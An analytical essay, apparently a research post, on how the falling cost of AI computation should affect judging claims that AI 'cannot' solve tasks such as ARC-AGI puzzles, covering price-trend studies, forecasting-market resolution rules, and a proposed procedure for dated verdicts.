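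In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined results from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of each model's ability, matched it to posted prices per token, and estimated how the price of a given ability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely changed them. Companies mostly released better models at similar prices, so half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. From January to July 2026, the estimated price of a given ability did not fall at all.

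If the price per token fell 1.7-fold a year, o3-preview's cost gap would have taken over 13 years to close. But price per token is the wrong input for the formula because it leaves out how many tokens a model needs. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost more than o3-preview's were estimated to cost, yet its cost per puzzle was 390 times lower.

Zhu's index also averages over the whole market, whereas Roodman followed the cheapest option. That explains only part of the difference, because when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price per token fell by 37% a year at one level and 57% at a higher one. The rest presumably comes from the number of tokens per question and from the different tests and months the two studies cover.

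Zhu also tried to estimate the change in price per completed task, to account for the number of tokens used, but got no clear answer. Three methods gave a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, all compatible with no change. Zhu withdrew a result about these prices from an earlier version of the paper. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's study. Zhu concludes that the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, so they don't contradict it.

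One of Zhu's checks bears on whether practice makes ability look cheaper than it is. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models released in different years, which might mean that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out these six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but with one estimation method it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. The choice of benchmarks can therefore greatly change the estimated fall in price even when it hardly affects the ranking.

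### When the cost stays high

Epoch AI gave an example of a slower fall in its reply to Ord. The cost of scoring 27% on FrontierMath fell about threefold in eight months. That is still about fivefold a year, enough to close a 912-fold gap in a little over four years.

Averages can also obscure long periods when nothing gets cheaper. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports that on some of the tests in Epoch AI's study, costs stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. An earlier Epoch AI study of prices per token contains similar data. Matching the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a broad multiple-choice exam cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023, $7.50 in May 2024, $3.50 in July and $0.18 by February 2025. Extrapolating from the fall between November and July would have given a February price of about $1.20. In that study, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold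 depending on the test and the score.

Studies of this kind probably also miss many tasks that stay expensive, because they track prices on well-known tests, where companies compete on score and cost. If a company pays a fortune to have an agent do an unusual job once, nobody else may ever try to do it more cheaply. Some jobs, such as proving an Erdős conjecture, only need to be done once, so it is more useful to ask how much it will cost to prove the next conjecture of similar difficulty.

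The cost can also stay high because the model is only part of it. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, who goes by Mira, objected that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected their combined cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The formula has to leave out whatever does not get cheaper. Suppose a task takes $4,500 of computation and a $100 check by an expert, while a person would do the whole job for $150. To match the person's price, the cost of computation has to fall 90-fold, to $50, which takes about two years at tenfold a year. If the person charged only $90, the system would cost more even with free computation, because the check alone costs $100.

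Experiments can also slow the fall in cost. In METR's speedrun test, they cost far more than the tokens. If the cost of experiments fell only because hardware got cheaper, at the rate Ord used of 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold fall would take nearly seven years. A better set-up might make it fall much faster.

Prices might even rise. Nils Lehr, another reader of the summary, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy to customers. If investors stopped covering those losses, AI could again cost more than a person on tasks where it had become cheaper, even though the technology was no worse.

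An expensive success is therefore good evidence that a cheap one will follow if the task resembles a popular test, a computer can check the answers, and most of the money goes on running the model. At most of these rates, a thousandfold fall in cost would take between one and a half and five years. The rates are much weaker evidence about a rare job that needs expert checking.

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meets all three conditions, and the gap between its cost and the human cost is much smaller. Astra cost $342 per solved game in September 2026, compared with about $35 for people. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, some system should match the human price by about the summer of 2027. At Ord's fourfold rate, that should happen by the spring of 2028.

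## How should a "cannot" claim be settled after an expensive success?

In September 2026, there was still no AI system that played the ARC-AGI-3 games for what it costs to pay a person. If prices keep falling, that will stop being true in 2027 or 2028, but people can't name the date until they agree whose pay and which prices to compare. To settle such claims, people need a rule about cost, preferably one they chose before the success. There are at least five such rules.

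### Counting success at any cost

Under the simplest rule, any genuine success refutes a "cannot" claim, whatever it cost. The rule tests whether a kind of system can do the task at all, so a change in price never overturns the result. ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for o3-preview tenfold and later lowered it, but o3-preview had still solved 87.5% of the puzzles.

Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) counts AI scores regardless of cost. (Manifold is a website where people bet on questions, mostly with play money.) The question would resolve yes if the best AI score, three months after ARC Prize announced a new test, was still less than half the human level. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, a user asked whether a system that spent more than $10,000 would count. The question's creator decided to ignore any spending limit because he wanted to compare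 the result with o3's, which he believed had cost up to $1,000 per puzzle. The real figure was at least three times higher, but the error doesn't affect how the question resolves, since the rule doesn't use cost.

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question on another forecasting site, has no cost condition in its title either. Metaculus resolved it as 20 December 2024, the day o3 was announced. Only the 1,024-sample runs had passed 85%, so Metaculus must have counted them despite their cost. But Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), a nearly identical question, was still open in November 2025. Its detailed conditions may be stricter, or perhaps nobody had got round to resolving it.

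People can game this rule by submitting a huge number of answers, or by having someone who knows the solutions pick the right one. So the rule needs a limit on the number of answers and a way of selecting among them that doesn't use the answer key. Even then, the verdict can be correct but useless to anyone deciding whether to buy the system.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related proposal to judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment also depends on legal and social obstacles. High cost is another reason not to deploy a system, so their principle favours counting expensive successes. But it doesn't quite settle the matter, since a definition can leave out deployment and still require a low price.

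### Setting a spending limit

Testing a system under a spending limit measures what it can do with given resources, which is useful for comparing systems. But the verdict may depend on a price nobody knows. People can often get around this by working out the price at which the verdict would change.

The Manifold question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* set a cost limit of roughly $10,000. When o3-preview scored 91.5%, OpenAI hadn't set a price, a situation the question's author had called unclear. But the run used 9.5 billion tokens, so it would have met the limit only if OpenAI charged less than $1.05 per million. OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million. No plausible price would have changed the answer, so the author could safely resolve the question as no.

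The two 6-sample runs are much harder to judge. Together they used 144.5 million tokens, so they stayed within a $10,000 limit if the price was below about $69 per million. ARC Prize has assumed a price of $60, then $600, then $80. A careful referee would have called this case undecided until OpenAI set a price, and it would still be undecided, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize went partway toward this in March 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, Knoop said ARC Prize was keeping the label "preview" on o3 to reflect the uncertainty about its price.

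A token limit avoids the problem of prices, but people then have to agree on which tokens count. Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* concerned whether a model would match o3-preview's announced scores on three tests, including its 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, with at most a million tokens per question. Its author thought o3-preview had used 5.7 billion tokens per puzzle. That was the total for 100 puzzles, so it had used 57 million per puzzle, spread over 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 each. o3-preview had therefore met the limit on ARC before he wrote the question if the limit applied to each attempt, but had used 57 times the limit if it applied to all the attempts at a puzzle together.

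When he realised this, the author considered cancelling the question. He then leaned towards resolving it yes, because anything else would feel unfair to the people who had bet on it. But he also noticed that the released o3 had scored lower than the preview on some tests, so perhaps no model had yet qualified. The question eventually resolved yes.

Developers can also keep a run within a limit by shifting spending to training. ARC Prize's testing policy allows submissions up to $10,000 in running costs but doesn't limit training costs. The policy also caps ARC Prize's own evaluations at $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize published twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra that each cost more. If it had enforced the cap, it couldn't have reported Astra's 99.9% score. Publishing the result was more informative, but an organisation that waives its limit for an interesting model should say so, because readers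 may otherwise assume that a missing score means a failed attempt.

### Requiring human-cost parity

Human-cost parity measures whether a system can compete with people for paid work. The research group AI Impacts used this standard in a survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, and told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of adoption. A machine that did everything better than people but at ten times their wages would not meet the definition.

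For individual tasks, the same survey used a looser standard. It told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could, if it chose, build a system for it within a year. By that standard, o3-preview's success counts, although it fails the cost condition in the general definition. Comparisons between the dates researchers gave for single tasks and those they gave for all tasks must therefore allow for the different treatment of cost.

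The easiest way to game a parity rule is to choose a person whose pay gives the verdict you want. Human work on a puzzle costs $5 at Chollet's rate and 17 cents at $20 an hour. A company can also leave out the cost of checking the answers, or sell its system at a loss for a few months. When the system's price is unknown, it again helps to calculate the price at which the verdict would change. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3-preview would have matched Chollet's $5 per solved puzzle at about $11 per million tokens, less than a fifth of o1's price. With 1,024 samples, OpenAI would have had to charge less than 8 cents per million tokens.

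Unlike a verdict on whether something is possible, a parity verdict may have to be reversed later if prices rise.

### Giving two dated verdicts

A referee can also record separately when a system first did the task and when one first did it at an affordable price. Chollet more or less did this in his report on o3 for ARC Prize. He called the system's ability to adapt genuine but not yet economical, and advised readers to plan for it to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

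For a score of at least 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles, the date of the first success at any cost is 20 December 2024. If affordable means $5 per solved puzzle, the date of the first affordable success probably falls between December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro still cost $11.64 per task, and July 2026, when Alberto described GPT-5.6 Sol's cost as negligible. A revised price can change only the second date.

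Both verdicts must refer to the same achievement, or a company could claim the first with an expensive model and the second with a cheap one that scores much lower. GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at 67 cents per task, which doesn't show that a score of 87.5% had become affordable. The system must also be for sale, or customers can't get the result at that price.

### Publishing the whole curve

An evaluator can test a system at many levels of spending and publish all the scores instead of choosing one budget. Readers can then look up the score for their own budget, whether it is $1 or $1,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize plots score against cost on its leaderboard and connects each model's results at different reasoning settings.

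If the price of a model's tokens changes, all its costs change by the same factor, so its curve on a logarithmic chart moves sideways without changing shape. This changes its position relative to other models, which is why ARC Prize's new price estimate in March 2025 made o3-preview's lead over the o1 models look much smaller to Ord, although its score hadn't changed. Evaluators should therefore publish token counts too, so readers can apply a new price themselves.

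A curve with gaps can mislead. In his essay for Forethought, Ord objected that ARC Prize's chart of the o3-preview results didn't show o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers couldn't compare them directly. The $10,000 cut-off on ARC Prize's leaderboard also leaves gaps. But complete curves are expensive. The twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 in total. Even with a complete curve, people who have made a bet still need to agree on which point settles it.

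For most arguments, two dated verdicts seem best, published with token counts. They preserve the distinction people usually argue about, and the record that a system did the task stands even if prices later change. A spending limit is better for a prize, because entrants need to know in advance how much they may spend.

### Betting on the Grand Prize

The markets on ARC Prize's Grand Prize show that a question's terms can differ greatly from what its title suggests. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* describes a contest with about $0.42 of computation per task. Its primary rule requires a winning entry to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. In June 2026, traders gave this a 45% chance. One trader who had bet against it estimated 12%, because the best open program had scored 24% and the best commercial model he cited had reached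 only about 77%.

His reasoning makes sense under the primary rule, but under another clause, if ARC Prize changes the test or the threshold, the outcome depends on whether it pays, or makes a binding commitment to pay, "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize". By June, ARC Prize had given that name to the $275,000 award for the best written account of a solution. It planned to announce the winners on 4 December, four weeks before the market's deadline. Traders could therefore argue for a yes even if every program scored far below 85%. Others could reply that ARC Prize had kept the threshold and attached it to a different award, so the primary rule still applied.

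To prevent this sort of trouble, an earlier Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, would keep its bar at 85% even if the organisers changed their requirements. Four days before the o3 announcement, traders put the chance of the prize being claimed at 49%. But the rule fixed only the percentage, not the puzzles, and ARC Prize moved the contest to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. One user had already complained that such a switch would be "really unfair" to people who had put a lot of work into solutions, unless the organisers had warned them. By November 2025, a similar market, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, had fallen to 9%, and nobody won the prize that year.

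None of these markets could have settled whether AI can solve the puzzles, because closed models weren't eligible. A better question would specify the puzzles, the score, the systems allowed, the source of the prices and what happens if any of these changes. A question can also take cost into account without setting a limit. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* ranked organisations by score and used cost per task only to break ties.

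### Did anyone move the goalposts?

Suppose a critic says that no language model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, and a company spends $456,000 to show that one can. If the critic then says he meant at a cost of $5 a puzzle, he is being unfair to the company, which couldn't have known about this limit. He could also lower the limit to 5 cents after the next success.

Suppose the manager of a puzzle-solving service assures her staff, who earn $5 per puzzle, that AI can't replace them. She doesn't mention a price, but she plainly implies one, since no employer would replace them with a system that costs $4,560 per puzzle. So the success of o3-preview at that price doesn't refute her claim.

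To tell these cases apart, a referee should look at what the speaker said and did before the success. An explicit budget, or words such as "at any price", should settle the matter. Otherwise, the speaker's reasons are often the best guide. If he argued that language models can only repeat patterns they have memorised, the verdict shouldn't depend on price, but it should if he argued from wages. His bets, the prizes he offered and the audience he was addressing at the time can also help. His later explanations deserve the least weight, because by then he knows which meaning would make him right. If two readings are still plausible, the referee should give a verdict on each and not declare a winner.

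ARC Prize had set its $10,000 limit months before OpenAI's run, so it didn't change its standard when it refused to rank the 1,024-sample result. The creator of a Manifold question with the same limit didn't change the standard either, although one trader admitted to trading before reading the full terms. Ignoring the limit out of sympathy would have been unfair to everyone who had read it.

But ARC Prize set no cost limit in its launch claim that LLMs "cannot generate new reasoning", and the reason it gave concerned memorisation. It later wrote on its page for *ARC-AGI-2* that the core question was not just whether AI could acquire a skill but also "at what efficiency or cost?", and called efficiency a core principle behind the test. That standard is reasonable for the new puzzles, but ARC Prize stated it too late for it to defend the 2024 claim.

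Chollet, however, accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. He defended his earlier claim by arguing that o3 was a different kind of system from the LLMs he had criticised, not by pointing to its cost. People who accuse him of moving the goalposts would do better to examine that argument than his remarks about price.

Critics can also fairly object to the cost of a success if they concede the success. Ord (2025) granted that the 1,024-sample result was "something" but added that this was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle". That is a separate claim about intelligence, and someone could agree with it while accepting that o3-preview had done the task.

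### What will people use the answer for?

Safety evaluators want to know what an attacker could do with a model, so they have good reason to count an expensive success. OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version committed the company to approximating everything the relevant adversary could get out of a model, and to testing with the most capable settings and the best available harnesses.

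A low spending limit would defeat this purpose. None of the models AISI tested could complete its simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could do it. Even at $80 per million, 30 million tokens would cost $2,400, which would hardly deter a criminal who expected to steal far more.

Evaluators also have to think about later prices. If a dangerous task costs $50,000 today and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the average Epoch AI found for popular tests, it will cost about $3,850 in a year and $300 in two. A company that only sells access to its model can withdraw it before then, but it can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

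Safety evaluators should still consider cost. An attack that costs $1 billion is out of reach for nearly everyone, so evaluators should match the budget to the attacker they are worried about. They should also be wary of retail prices, which ARC Prize uses in its testing policy. Those prices are right for a customer, but someone who has stolen a model pays only for the computers to run it, and may be able to afford far more attempts than the same money would buy at retail.

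An economist who predicts that AI will replace translators next year needs a different rule. If she counted a successful $1 million translation as evidence, she would predict job losses even though employers had no reason to replace anyone. She should ask whether an acceptable AI translation costs less than a translator charges, and whether publishers have reasons other than price to keep their translators.

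The two professions also differ in which mistake is worse. If a safety evaluator wrongly reports that a model can carry out an attack, the developer may waste money on precautions, but if she wrongly reports that it can't, the developer may release a dangerous model. The economist has less reason to prefer one mistake to the other. The same expensive success can therefore justify precautions today without giving employers a reason to change their plans.

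### A procedure and four sample claims

A referee could settle most of these disputes as follows:

1. Write down the original claim and its date. Specify the task, the score that counts as success, the kind of system and the number of answers it may submit.
2. Use evidence from before the success to decide what cost condition the speaker stated or implied. If two readings remain plausible, judge both.
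3. Check that the success was genuine. The system must have chosen its own final answers, without access to the solutions, and the result should be too good to put down to luck.
4. Record the tokens used, the price and the date of the price. If the price is uncertain, work out where the verdict would change, and leave the verdict open if that point lies within the plausible range.
5. Give dated verdicts on whether the task is possible and on whether a system can do it at the required cost. Reopen only the second if prices change.

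The four claims below are invented. Suppose different people made them in June 2024 about the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and each person counted a score of 85% as success.

| Sample claim | Verdict in December 2024 | Verdict in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. "No system built on a language model will ever solve these puzzles, whatever it costs." | False | False |
| B. "No AI system can solve them for a total of $10,000." | Not refuted | False |
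| C. "No AI system can solve them for what it costs to pay people." | Not refuted | Probably false at $5 per puzzle, undecided at 17 cents |
| D. "AI cannot solve these puzzles." | False if it meant at any cost, otherwise not refuted | False |

o3-preview's 87.5% refuted claim A. Chollet and Lambert disagreed about how o3-preview worked, but both thought it had a language model at its core. If the speaker had said that no language model could solve the puzzles on its own, the verdict would depend on which of them was right. Chance is a smaller worry. With only 100 puzzles, the score could easily be six points above or below what o3-preview would have averaged on a much larger set, but the claim was about these 100.

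The December 2024 results did not refute Claim B. The 6-sample run cost about $2,000 but scored only 75.7%, and the 1,024-sample run would have met the cost limit only at a price below $1.75 per million tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro refuted the claim a year later, when it scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, or $1,164 for 100 puzzles. It would still have refuted the claim at eight times that price.

For claim C, the referee has to decide which people the speaker meant. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12.90 per solved puzzle, too much even by Chollet's standard of $5. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored above 90%, so it met that standard if it cost less than about $4.50 per task. Alberto's word "negligible" suggests that it did. To beat a worker who earns $20 an hour and needs 30 seconds per puzzle, it would have had to cost no more than about 15 cents per task, and "negligible" is too vague to show whether it did.

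Claim D has no budget, stated reason or known audience, so in December 2024 the referee could only have given both verdicts. In November 2026 the speaker's meaning hardly matters, because GPT-5.2 Pro has solved the puzzles for about the price of a lunch each. The claim now holds only if the speaker meant that AI could not solve them for less than the cheapest person would charge.
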